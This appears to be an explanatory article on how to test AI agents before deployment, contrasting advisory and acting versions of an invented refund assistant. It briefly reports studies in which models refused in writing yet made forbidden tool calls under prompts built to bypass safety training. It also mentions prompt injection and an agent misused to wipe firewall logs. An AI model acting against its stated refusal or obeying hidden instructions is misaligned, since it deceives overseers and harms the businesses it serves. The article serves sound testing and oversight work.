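# Testing AI agents before deployment: how the tests differ for systems that recommend and systems that act

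## Recommenders, agents that act, and the steps between

An AI agent is a system in which a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses steps and uses software tools to pursue a goal. A shop might use one to answer customers, and a bank might use one to prepare loan decisions. Before an agent is deployed, testers need to find out how well it works and what happens when it fails. Their methods depend a great deal on whether the agent can only advise or also act. A read-only recommender can look things up and advise a person but has no tool that changes anything. Other agents have execution authority, which is permission to change things through tools, for example to pay, delete, send or order.

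Definitions of "agent" vary. In a letter to the US standards agency NIST, the AI developer Anthropic (2026) wrote that the term has no settled definition yet, and described agents as systems that work out what actions to take and then take them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only systems with write access to a computer, which would exclude a pure recommender. A wider definition that includes recommenders is more useful for testing, because a recommender can become an acting agent when its owner connects one more tool, even if the model and instructions stay the same.

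### What an agent is made of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* illustrates the parts of an agent with one that files travel expenses. The model reads photographs of receipts and works out what to do with them. The harness holds the model's instructions and limits, such as a rule to flag anything over a hundred dollars. Tools connect the model to other software, which it needs to file the expenses. The environment is where the agent runs, including the files and networks it can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance by cyber-security agencies from five countries, also lists memory, which carries information forward from earlier work, and execution privileges, which are permissions to use particular tools and systems. The agencies say these privileges directly determine how much risk an agent can introduce.

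The parts work in a loop. The model plans a step, the harness runs the tool and returns the result, and the model uses that result to plan the next step. This continues until the task is finished or the agent stops to ask a person.

Developers test their models before release, but those results don't cover what a company builds with a model it buys. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together. The model's developer has never seen the buyer's harness, tools or permissions.

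Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured one way in which the two kinds of test can give different results. They gave six leading models mock tools in six regulated fields, including finance and pharmaceuticals, and sent requests that should not have led to any forbidden tool call. Most of the requests were worded to bypass the model's safety training. They then scored the model's written reply and its tool calls separately. All six models sometimes refused in writing while making the forbidden call in the same run. The researchers also varied a few sentences of the instructions. One version told the model to check that an action was authorised before calling any tool, and another told it to call tools proactively. Changing the wording shifted the share of runs without forbidden calls by 21 percentage points in the least sensitive model and by 57 in the most sensitive. Even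 with the cautious wording, there were 219 cases in which a model refused in writing but made the forbidden call anyway.

The scoring counted attempts, and the mock tools returned all their data whatever the query, so the figures don't estimate harm in a real company. The effect of the wording matters more here, because those sentences are part of the harness and the company that deploys the agent usually writes them. The safety score can move by 57 points when a deployer edits a paragraph, so it depends on the wording as well as the model.

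*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a later experiment with 2,304 prompts, also found that a model's refusal rate in chat was a poor guide to the safety of its tool calls. In some cases, a model made unsafe tool calls for as many as 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

Little published evidence covers whole agents. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four of the 30 products in their index. Nearly all 30 are built on just three families of models. The index used public information available at the end of 2025, so some developers may have run tests that they did not publish. Either way, buyers will mostly have evidence about the model and will have to test the agent themselves.

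### The ladder of authority

The running example is an invented retailer whose refund assistant handles 10,000 requests a month. Version A reads the customer's message, the order and the returns policy, then advises a clerk, who decides and makes the payment. Version B issues refunds of up to $200 itself and prepares larger ones for a clerk to approve.

Between pure advice and unchecked action lie intermediate arrangements, and it helps to set them out as a ladder.

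| Step | What the agent may do | Where a person comes in | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Reads and advises | Decides, then carries out the action | The clerk reads "refund $60" and makes the payment |
| Drafts for approval | Prepares an action and executes it after a yes | Approves or rejects before anything happens | The assistant fills in the payment; the clerk presses a button |
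| Acts within reversible limits | Executes alone, under a cap, where staff can undo the result | Checks afterwards | The assistant adds store credit, which staff can cancel |
| Acts irreversibly or without review | Executes alone, and nobody can undo it or nobody looks | Too late, or never | The assistant sends money that the retailer cannot get back |

When software moves from recommending an action to drafting it, a person still decides but does less. A clerk who has to open the payment system and type an amount gets a second chance to notice that the amount is wrong, which an approval button doesn't provide. The software also now has a payment tool. An approval-gated agent, meaning one that carries out an action only after a person approves it, is safe only as long as the gate works, so the gate needs its own tests. A recommender has no gate that can fail, provided that its "read-only"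 tools really change nothing.

When a system moves from drafting to acting within limits, a person reviews its actions after they take effect instead of before. Whether those actions are reversible then depends on whether someone who finds an error later can still undo its effects. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which came out of a workshop with about 140 experts, sorts tools into read-only, constrained write and write, and suggests asking of each action whether anyone can reverse it and whether its effects linger. A spending cap does not settle either question. Version B's $200 limit keeps each mistake small, but the assistant belongs on the reversible step only if the retailer can recover the money and somebody checks in time to try.

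*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) instead defines five levels by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Autonomy in this sense often rises with authority to change things, but not always. A "deep research" agent, NIST's example of a read-only system in an untrusted setting, can take many unsupervised steps across the open internet without changing anything. A cautious assistant that does one small thing at a time may still have the company's bank details.

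A single agent's actions can also fall on different steps. In Anthropic's own products, users can set each action to "always allow", "needs approval" or "block", so they can let the assistant read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation. Version B's actions vary in the same way. It reads orders without asking, drafts large refunds, pays small ones, and perhaps emails the customer a confirmation that can't be unsent. It makes more sense to rate the risk of each tool, together with the limits on it, because a test plan that rates the whole agent as medium risk will test the order lookup too much and the email too little.

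Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a rough idea of how real use is spread over these steps. It classified nearly a million tool calls made through the company's public interface for developers. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figures come from one provider, whose own model did the classifying. Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls, so the percentages may differ for other uses, such as a retailer's refund desk.

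Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from what the system is capable of. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, adds that an agent's authority should rise and fall with current evidence. His example is a trading agent that testers approved under certain assumptions about market volatility. When a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the evidence for letting the agent trade alone no longer applies, even though the agent has not changed. Its owner can then restrict it to smaller positions, require human approval or limit it to recommendations. Shajari has tried his method only in a simulated trading setting, but the argument does not depend on his software. A test result justifies a level of autonomy under the conditions of the test, so a retailer's test of Version B in March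 is weaker evidence about how it will perform in the week after Christmas.

### Why execution authority changes the test

A recommender's error has to get past a person before it does harm. Suppose that either version of the assistant gets one request in a hundred wrong, which makes 100 errors a month. If clerks catch a share *c* of Version A's errors, then 100 × (1 − *c*) get through, or 20 if the clerks catch four in five. The value of *c* depends on the clerks and their screens, and can only be measured in experiments with people. Testing Version A therefore means testing the software and the clerks together. For errors that Version B makes in its own payments, *c* is zero at the moment of payment, so the harm depends almost entirely on the software's own error rate and whatever limits hold when the software is wrong.

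The other difference is that an action changes what the agent sees next. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes agents as systems whose actions alter their environment, creating a feedback loop that can run for dozens or hundreds of steps. An early mistake can affect every later step and become visible only at the end. Suppose Version B sends a $150 refund and the payment system is slow to confirm it. The assistant checks the order, finds no refund, and pays again. The cap doesn't stop either payment because each is under $200. Later the order shows $300 refunded on a $150 purchase, and when the customer asks about it, the assistant has to reason from a record changed by its own mistake. Version A could make the same misjudgement at the start, but the order would stay the same while the clerk read the advice.

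A retailer can test much of Version A on last year's files by giving the assistant an old request and comparing its advice with what an experienced clerk would have done. A recommender also works in a loop, since one lookup leads to another, but its lookups don't change the records. Old files are a much weaker test of Version B. They contain the results of what clerks did at the time, so if the assistant does something different at step three, the files don't show what would happen at step four. Testers need a working copy of the order and payment systems that responds to whatever the assistant does.

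An acting agent can do damage without malfunctioning. In its letter to NIST, Anthropic describes a user who asks an agent to delete all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person. The user means only the emails that fit both descriptions, but the agent deletes every email that fits either. It has permission to delete email, and it is following the request as it understood it. A recommender that misread the request in the same way would produce a list that was much too long, and the user would have a chance to notice. Checking permissions alone will not find this kind of failure, so testers also have to compare what the agent did with what the user wanted.

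### The vocabulary of testing

A sandbox is an isolated copy of the working environment in which actions have no outside effect. Version B can pay out thousands of dollars there without moving any money. Each run produces a trajectory, which records the reasoning, the tool calls, what the tools returned, and the result. Huo and colleagues want testing to be based on trajectories because many failures are visible only there.

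An end-state check compares the database, files or accounts after a run with what they should be, so the test doesn't rely on the agent's own report. A flight-booking agent may tell the customer that the flight is booked, but Anthropic's guide counts the run as a success only if the reservation exists in the database. The guide also sketches a test for a support agent that checks both the end state and the trajectory. The end-state check confirms that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed. The trajectory check confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity, kept the refund to $100 or less and sent a confirmation. Both checks are necessary because an agent could refund the right amount without verifying the customer's identity, and the database would still be correct.

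Version B is easier to grade than Version A in this one respect, because testers can see from the accounts where the money went. After a run of Version A, the end-state check should show no change, so testers have to judge the advice itself, and two experienced clerks may disagree about it.

An acceptance threshold is a limit on failures, set before testing, that a system must stay within to be released. The retailer might decide to release Version B only if, in 1,000 sandbox runs, it never pays more than $200 without approval and pays a wrong amount at most five times. The limits are set first because a team with a launch date tends to accept almost any result.

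Several kinds of evidence inform such a decision. Analysis on paper identifies what could go wrong given the agent's tools and permissions. Simulated trials show how often things do go wrong in a sandbox, and attack tests show what a hostile outsider could make the agent do. Experiments with reviewers measure how many errors people catch when they read or approve an agent's work. Trial runs put the agent on live cases, at first recording its outputs without using them and later granting it real permissions in small steps. Incident reports describe failures elsewhere, and legal and audit documents set out what an organisation must be able to prove to outsiders.

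## Working out what to test from hazards and permissions

An agent can do too many things for testers to try them all. Before running any tests, they work out what the agent is able to do, how each action could go wrong, and which of those failures would matter. They then write a test with an acceptance threshold for each failure that matters. This work can begin before anyone has built the agent, when the design is still easier to change.

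### Listing what the agent can do

The list begins with the agent's tools but should go down to individual actions, because one tool often allows several. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) gives the example of a connection to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Through that connection, an agent can read proposed changes and also add its own code. The paper introduces the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, from GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. The framework analyses agents by capability, meaning what the system can do on its own, such as making payments or publishing official statements. Tools change quickly and many do the same job, so a rule about searching the internet will stay relevant longer than a rule about one search service. *AGENTSAFE* (2025), another governance framework, also starts with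 a profile of what the agent can do. Its example is a trading agent that can write and run code and start transactions by itself.

For each action, testers record what the agent's login permits, which may be much more than its instructions allow. Suppose Version B's instructions contain the $200 limit, but the payment system would accept a refund of any size from the assistant's account. The limit then holds only as long as the model obeys the instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar problem with an agent that installs software updates and can write to every file on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to. If the company removes that permission, testers only need to confirm that it is gone, rather than find out how the agent responds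 to every possible wording of the request.

Version A needs the same list. Its lookups should change nothing, but tools that look read-only sometimes have side effects. If a customer's message is marked as read when Version A opens it, a clerk who works through the unread messages will never see it.

The Directorate and its partner agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The table below does this for Version B with invented scores, where 5 is the most serious or the most likely.

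| Action | A mistake it could make | Impact | Likelihood | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Opens another customer's order and quotes from it | 3 | 2 | No, once the customer has read it |
| Pay a refund of up to $200 | Pays the wrong amount, or pays twice | 2 | 4 | Only if the retailer can get the money back |
| Prepare a larger refund | Fills in the wrong amount | 3 | 3 | Yes, until a clerk approves it |
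| Email the customer | Promises a refund that the policy does not allow | 2 | 3 | No |

The likelihood scores are guesses that help testers decide what to test first, and test results should replace them. Reversibility needs its own column because it can change the priority of an action with a modest impact score. The email moves no money, but staff can't take back a promise the customer has read.

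### Finding the ways an action can go wrong

People who list failures from memory tend to list the ones they have already seen, so a more systematic search helps. One way to organise the search comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides the work a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

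At the refund desk, both versions of the assistant gather and analyse information in the same way. Either might open the wrong order at the first stage or misread the returns policy at the second. At the third stage, Version A recommends a decision and the clerk decides, while Version B decides small refunds itself. Only Version B automates the fourth stage, where it might pay the right amount to the wrong account. Version B therefore shares most of Version A's hazards and adds others.

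The stages are less useful for predicting how people will behave. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it. For example, a clerk who used to work out refunds now checks them. In a reply to the researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. A more general prediction, from NASA slides, is that a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails. That is a good reason to test failures at the fourth stage thoroughly, but a retailer can't use it to predict how many errors its clerks will notice.

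A list of possible consequences also helps with the search. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports the five types of risk in the framework for agents that Singapore published in January 2026: erroneous actions, unauthorised actions, biased or unfair actions, data breaches and disruption to connected systems. Khoo and colleagues add that a failure can begin when the agent performs badly, an outsider manipulates it or a tool breaks. Testers can pair each of the five risks with each of these three causes, which gives them 15 questions to ask about each action.

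When handling a small refund, the assistant could make an error by paying too much, or act without authorisation by paying without checking who the customer is. It would be acting unfairly if it refused refunds more often to customers who write in poor English. It could cause a data breach by putting one customer's address in another's confirmation, or disrupt the payment system by sending the same request repeatedly. Some combinations of consequence and cause make little sense, and Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support. This keeps the list short but could remove a hazard specific to one company. Huo and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of the agent's trajectories with experts in the field, which can reveal such hazards. For example, an experienced refund clerk will know that some customers send back a different item from the one they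 bought.

### One unsafe action worked through

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), an engineering method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helps find failures that occur even when every part works as intended. The Directorate and its partners recommend it for agents because security risks often come from how components interact.

An analyst using STPA first names the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then diagrams which parts of the system control which others and what information each controller gets back. Next, the analyst asks how each command in the diagram could be unsafe, and finally looks for what might cause that.

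At the refund desk, the loss is money the retailer cannot recover, and the dangerous condition is an order whose refunds total more than the customer paid. The assistant sends commands to the payment system and reads the result from the order record, while staff control the assistant through its limits and a stop switch. The table applies STPA's four standard questions about a command to "pay refund".

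| How the command could be unsafe | At the refund desk |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it when it should | A customer returns the goods and never gets the money |
| The controller gives it when it should not | The assistant pays a second refund while the first is still going through |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The assistant pays before the warehouse has received the goods |
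| The controller stops too soon or goes on too long | After a product recall, the assistant pays half of a batch of refunds and stops |

The second row is the double refund described earlier, in which the payment system was slow to confirm a payment of $150. The analysis shows several ways this could happen, none of which requires a fault in the model or the payment system. The order record may show only completed refunds, so the assistant can't see a payment in progress. The assistant may take a missing confirmation to mean that the payment failed. The customer may write twice and start two runs at once, neither with access to the other. Or a clerk may refund the order by hand while the assistant is working on it.

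The analyst can now write a rule that refunds on an order, including any in progress, must never total more than its price. The retailer can enforce it by giving each refund a unique reference, so that the payment system rejects a repeat. Testers then try to break the rule in the sandbox. They delay the confirmation by ten seconds, by ten minutes and indefinitely, send a second message from the customer during the delay, and have a clerk refund the same order. After each run, an end-state check adds up the refunds. The acceptance threshold might be no excess refunds in 500 runs, although the tests could still miss a rare failure.

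The same analysis is worth doing for Version A, where the assistant only advises and the clerk gives the command to pay. If the clerk's screen uses the same order record, the clerk can't see the payment in progress either, and may well follow the advice to pay again. A reviewer protects against the assistant's mistakes only when the reviewer has information that the assistant lacked or misread. The diagram makes this problem easy to spot because it shows the clerk and the assistant relying on the same source.

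### Cutting the list down

These methods produce long lists, and no team can test everything on them equally well. Khoo and colleagues score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and an organisation sets a minimum for each score. Risks that reach both minimums need technical controls, such as filters or limits on what the agent can do.

Two hypothetical agents illustrate the method. The "Researcher" searches the web and writes reports, and 38 of the risks in the register apply to it. Ten of those reach the minimum scores of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and the team must put 17 controls in place. The "Vibe Coder" builds a web application from a user's description and installs it on a test site. For this agent, 48 risks apply and 25 reach its company's minimums. Comparing 10 with 25 overstates the effect of being able to act, because the second company is more cautious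 and sets its minimum for likelihood at 3 instead of 4. The scores also come from the authors' judgement rather than from tests.

The individual scores are more informative than the totals. The Researcher's risk of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that the agent reads) scores 4 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The Vibe Coder's risk of deleting database tables scores only 3 and 4, so the agent that mostly reads and writes reports has the more serious of the two risks. Khoo and colleagues gave the deletion a 3 for impact because the application runs only on a test site, so it would probably score higher elsewhere. A score like this applies only to a particular installation, and copying it into a plan for a live database would underestimate the danger.

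The framework leads from risks to controls, so a test plan also needs to test the controls. Khoo and colleagues warn that a filter trained on past attacks may not recognise new ones. They also note that risks can arise from combinations of capabilities. An agent that can read customer records and send email can leak data, which it could not do with either ability alone, so a plan that tests each tool separately would miss this risk.

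### Estimating the loss

A simple formula helps to compare hazards and to set thresholds:

expected monthly loss = cases × error rate × share of errors that nobody catches before harm × cost per error

Suppose all 10,000 monthly requests are for refunds under $200, each version gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs the retailer $100. Suppose also that clerks catch 60% of Version A's errors and nobody checks Version B's payments before they go out.

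- Version A: 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.40 × $100 = $4,000 a month
- Version B: 10,000 × 0.01 × 1.00 × $100 = $10,000 a month

The 60% is the least certain of these figures. If the clerks caught 80%, Version A's loss would fall to $2,000.

The retailer can also use the formula to work out the highest error rate it can accept. If it is willing to lose $4,000 a month, Version B's error rate can be at most $4,000 ÷ (10,000 × $100), or 0.4%. The model and instructions that were good enough for Version A would have to make fewer than half as many errors before the retailer could remove the clerk without losing more money to mistakes.

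If a clerk earning $20 an hour spends two minutes checking each of Version A's recommendations, the checking costs about $6,700 a month, more than the $6,000 in losses it prevents. On these figures, the retailer might reasonably prefer Version B. But the comparison leaves out the effect on customers, and a customer who is wrongly denied a refund may lose more than the retailer does.

The expected loss also depends on whether actions can be reversed. If Version B gives store credit instead of money, staff can review the day's credits and cancel the wrong ones before customers spend them. If they cancel 70% of the wrong credits in time, the monthly loss would be $3,000, less than with a clerk checking every recommendation. Some customers will spend the credit within minutes, so the tests need to check whether staff can cancel that many in time.

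### When the average misleads

An average monthly loss is a good guide when errors are small, frequent and independent. Software errors often meet none of these conditions. If the assistant misreads one clause of the returns policy, it will probably make the same mistake for every customer the clause applies to.

Two faults in Version B could each have an expected loss of $10,000 a month and still need quite different tests. Suppose the first causes 100 wrong payments of $100 every month, and the second has a 1% chance each month of making the assistant repeat the same refunds until it has paid out $1 million. The retailer would see the small errors in the first week. It would have about an 89% chance (0.99^12) of going a whole year without seeing the large one, and by then the staff would probably trust the system.

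The $200 limit does not prevent this, since 5,000 payments of $200 make $1 million, but a limit on the daily total does. If refunds usually total about $20,000 a day, a $30,000 ceiling leaves room for busy days and caps the loss at $30,000 for each day the fault goes unnoticed. Testers can check the ceiling by forcing the assistant into a loop in the sandbox and confirming that the payments stop. They don't need to estimate how often such a rare fault will occur.

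Minimum scores like those of Khoo and colleagues can fail in the same way. A risk with the maximum impact of 5 but a likelihood of 2 is excluded if the minimum likelihood is 3 or 4. A retailer that uses such scores also needs a rule that keeps any hazard that could cause a very large or irreversible loss in the plan, however unlikely it seems. For some of these hazards, the retailer should not give the agent authority to take the action at all. The Directorate and its partners advise against letting agents carry out high-impact actions without human approval. They add that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary.

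### Whether authority is the right yardstick

The argument so far is that the power to act makes an agent riskier and its test plan longer. One objection is that authority to act is a poor measure of danger. Bad advice about a cancer diagnosis or a mortgage can ruin someone's life, while an agent that adds $5 of store credit on its own can hardly hurt anybody. A company that sorts its agents by authority would test the store credit agent closely and approve the medical adviser with little scrutiny.

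The loss formula supports much of this objection. A bank's assistant might advise loan officers on 1,000 applications a month and be wrong in 1% of cases. If the officers catch 60% of the errors and each remaining error costs the applicant or the bank $20,000, the expected loss would be 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.40 × $20,000, or $80,000 a month. That is eight times the loss from Version B, though the bank's assistant has no authority to act. Khoo and colleagues also make impact depend on the setting, treating risks in medicine and education as more critical than those in less sensitive fields, and hiring as more sensitive than office work.

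Harm from advice can also be harder to detect. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan, it never finds out that the applicant would have repaid.

Within a given field, the system's authority still affects the expected loss. If the bank let its assistant decide loans alone, the share of errors that nobody catches would rise from 40% to 100%, and the expected loss would rise from $80,000 to $200,000. The refund desk's loss rises by the same factor of 2.5 when the retailer replaces Version A with Version B. The loss depends on the stakes, and removing the reviewer multiplies it by one divided by the share of errors that reviewers used to miss. If reviewers catch almost nothing, that factor is close to one, so a recommender whose advice people nearly always follow carries almost the same risk as an agent that acts.

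The stakes should therefore determine how strict the thresholds are and how much effort goes into testing, while the agent's authority largely determines which tests are necessary. A loan adviser with no payment tool can't pay twice, so it doesn't need a test for duplicate payments, however high the stakes.

Under the principle of validated deployment, an organisation matches its evaluations and release criteria to the agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of the field in which it works, and what it is able to do. The criteria cover updates and withdrawal as well as the first release, and the organisation reassesses the agent while it is running. The agent's developer builds test environments and grading methods. The company that deploys the agent sets criteria for its own circumstances, including how much autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it, and outside evaluators check independently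 that the agent meets these criteria. The principle doesn't provide thresholds, so a retailer, for example, still has to decide how many wrong refunds it can accept.

### What the full plan contains

The table sets out a complete plan for each version of the refund assistant.

| Part of the plan | Version A, which recommends | Version B, which acts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and versions | Version numbers for the model, instructions, lookup tools, returns policy and clerk's screen | The same, plus the payment and email tools, their limits and their logins |
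| Hazards | Wrong or unfair advice; disclosure of another customer's data | The same, plus wrong, repeated, late or missing actions |
| Accuracy | Compare advice on past cases with the judgement of experienced clerks | The same, plus end-state checks on refunds in a sandbox |
| Side effects | Confirm that a run changes no records | Check all records after a run, including those that the task should leave alone |
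| Failure of tools | Supply missing, slow or outdated order data and see whether the assistant warns the clerk | The same, plus payments that fail, or that succeed without a confirmation |
| Permissions | Confirm that the login cannot change anything | Attempt payments above the limit, to the wrong account and without approval |
| Attack | Hide instructions in messages to distort the advice or extract data | The same, plus attempts to trigger a payment or an email |
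| Reviewers | Measure how many wrong recommendations clerks catch | Measure how many wrong large refunds clerks approve, and how soon staff find wrong small ones |
| Stopping and rollback | Switch off the advice and check that clerks can work without it | Stop the assistant halfway through a payment, recover the money and restore the previous version |
| Logs | What the assistant read, what it advised and what the clerk decided | The same, plus every tool call, amount, approval and result |
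| Live trial | Record advice without showing it to clerks, then show it to a few of them | Record proposed payments without making them, then allow small ones under a low daily total |
| Sign-off | Head of customer service | Heads of customer service, finance and security |
| Events that force a retest | A new model, new instructions, a new returns policy or a new screen for clerks | The same, plus a new tool, a higher limit or a change to the payment system |

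Much of the right-hand column repeats the left, so a retailer that has tested Version A can reuse many of its test cases, but not the results, because Version B has different tools and instructions. Cartagena and Teixeira found that a few sentences of instructions can greatly change which tool calls a model makes. The Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating an agent at several levels of autonomy. The retailer could run the same sandbox cases first with the assistant recommending refunds, then with it drafting them for approval, and then with it paying them. If errors become more common at one level, the retailer knows where to look for the cause.

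Teams may easily neglect the row on tool failure. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7–8% of tests dealt with matters such as security, performance and resilience. Most of those tests concerned security, so very few covered what happens when a service is slow or unavailable. The double refund starts with that kind of delay. Those projects may not be typical of what large companies do in private, but a retailer that buys an agent shouldn't assume that the supplier has tested for slow payments.

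Huo and colleagues advise stating acceptance thresholds for many runs instead of one, because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail at it on the next. They also recommend separate criteria for correct results, safety and compliance. Separate criteria prevent a good average from hiding a serious failure. An assistant that pays 99.8% of refunds correctly but skips the identity check in one case in twenty should not pass.

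There is no accepted standard for when an agent has been tested enough. Huo and colleagues report that practitioners rely on their own judgement, with rules that differ from project to project. A retailer can at least count how many of the hazards on its list have a test, and record why the others do not. Nobody can test for a hazard nobody has thought of, so Version B also needs its daily ceiling and stop switch, which limit the damage whatever the cause.

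## Repeated trials in simulated environments

Testers repeat each task many times in a sandbox because one successful run shows that an agent can do the task, but not how often it will succeed.

### Building a trial

A simulated trial needs a starting state (the contents of the database before the run), a task, a customer, tools, and a grader that decides whether the run succeeded. A second language model usually plays the customer, and mock tools stand in for the real order and payment systems.

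Several later tests build on the design of *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark, or fixed set of tasks for comparing systems. Half of it takes place in an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop's policy doesn't allow both, so she will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. However the conversation goes, the grader passes the run if the final database matches one in which the agent returned the bottle and changed nothing else, and if the agent's messages contain both amounts.

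The customer's instructions, which the agent never sees, must lead to a single correct result. If they left out the payment method, the model playing the customer might choose a different card in each run, and the grader would fail an agent that had done nothing wrong. To find faulty tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each retail task at least 40 times with one model and inspected the ones it rarely or never completed.

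The retailer's test for double refunds fits the same design. A simulated customer writes twice, and a mock payment tool issues refunds immediately but delays confirming them.

### Grading advice

Testers grade Version A's advice by comparing it with a decision that experienced clerks agreed on beforehand. If the clerks can't agree, the grader should accept either answer, or testers should drop the case.

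Testers also need to check the cited sources. Version A might recommend the right refund but cite a clause that the retailer replaced last year. Ordinary software can check that the clause exists in the current policy, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the advice.

If the assistant gives the clerk a confidence score, testers should check that too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each task. A well-calibrated agent is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. The researchers also measured discrimination, which is whether an agent reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. If Version A reports 90% confidence in every recommendation and is right 90% of the time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its score doesn't help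 the clerk decide which recommendations to check. The researchers found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on customer-service tasks but not on a set of general research tasks.

Some test cases should be unanswerable because the order record is missing or the policy doesn't cover the situation. In these cases, Version A should tell the clerk that it can't advise. Testers have to mix them with ordinary cases and count both how often it advises when it should decline and how often it declines when it should advise, since an assistant that always declined would handle every unanswerable case correctly.

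### Grading actions

For Version B, the end-state check first verifies the refund's amount, customer and account. It should then compare the whole database before and after the run, because the assistant might pay the right refund but also overwrite the customer's address. τ-bench does this by requiring an exact match. An agent can also affect things outside the database, so the sandbox needs a mock outbox that stores every email.

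Duplicate payments are easy to miss. If the order record shows only whether an order has been refunded, it will look the same after one payment or two. The mock payment system needs its own ledger so the grader can count the payments.

To test recovery from a half-finished job, testers interrupt a run after the payment but before the assistant updates the order record, then start a new run on the same request. The assistant should find the earlier payment and update the record without paying again. Testers repeat this for every step that changes something, interrupting the run after that step.

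Testers also send the stop command at different points and check whether the assistant changes anything afterwards. A payment that has already been sent may be impossible to recall, but the log should show it so that staff know it was made. The command should cut off the assistant's access to its tools, so that stopping doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

τ-bench checks only the final database and the agent's messages, not the trajectory. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could therefore issue a return without asking the customer to confirm it, which violates the shop's policy, and still succeed.

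### Scores on τ-bench and its successors

The best model that Yao and colleagues tested in 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of a harder set about airline bookings. They examined 36 failed retail runs. In 55% of these, the agent entered a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it misapplied the shop's rules, and in 19% it dealt with only part of the request.

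Removing the written policy from the agent's instructions lowered GPT-4o's airline score from 33% to 11%, but its retail score only from 61% to 57%. The model had apparently completed most of the retail tasks by common sense rather than by following the policy. A retailer should therefore write extra test cases for any clause that differs from what most shops do, because an agent that ignores the policy will fail only those cases.

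Scores have since risen a great deal, though unevenly. *TabAgent* (2026) describes the telephone-company setting added in τ²-bench as one where the agent and the simulated customer both act on a shared environment. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest telecom score, 99.3%, on *Tau2 Telecom*, LLM Stats' list of published results. All 30 scores on the list are self-reported, and none has been independently verified. Sierra, the company where τ-bench originated, puts the best models at about 85% on customer-service tasks by text. Scores for agents handling the same tasks by voice rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026.

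Agents score much lower when they have to find the rules themselves. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on banking tasks whose rules are spread across about 700 linked documents. The best agent completed about 25.5% of the tasks on a single attempt. By May 2026, the best score had reached 37.4%, according to Barres (2026), one of the benchmark's creators. Finding the right documents is only part of the difficulty. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) reports that the best model in the original tests completed just under 40% of the tasks even when the researchers supplied the necessary documents.

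Newer models may already do better, but the spread of scores should make buyers cautious. A supplier could truthfully advertise that its agent uses a model that scores 99%, yet the agent might still fail most requests that depend on the buyer's own documents. *Learning on the Job* (2026) argues that most real deployments resemble the banking tasks, since organisations rely on internal knowledge that was not in the model's training data.

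### Succeeding every time

Most of these scores give the average success rate for a single attempt. Yao and colleagues also introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of *k* separate attempts. If testers run a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times, they can estimate it as

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. Testers then average the result over all the tasks.

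Suppose Version B handles a particular refund correctly in 8 of 10 runs, and *k* is 4. Of the 210 ways to choose four runs from the ten, 70 include only successes, so pass^4 is 70/210, or 0.33. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 0.8^4, or 0.41. That method overestimates on average, because a success rate that is too high by chance raises the result more than one that is too low by the same amount reduces it.

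An agent with a high success rate can still be inconsistent. If it succeeds 90% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or 43%.

GPT-4o's retail results show why testers should also look at each task separately. If its chance of success had been 61% on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. It was actually just under 25%, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

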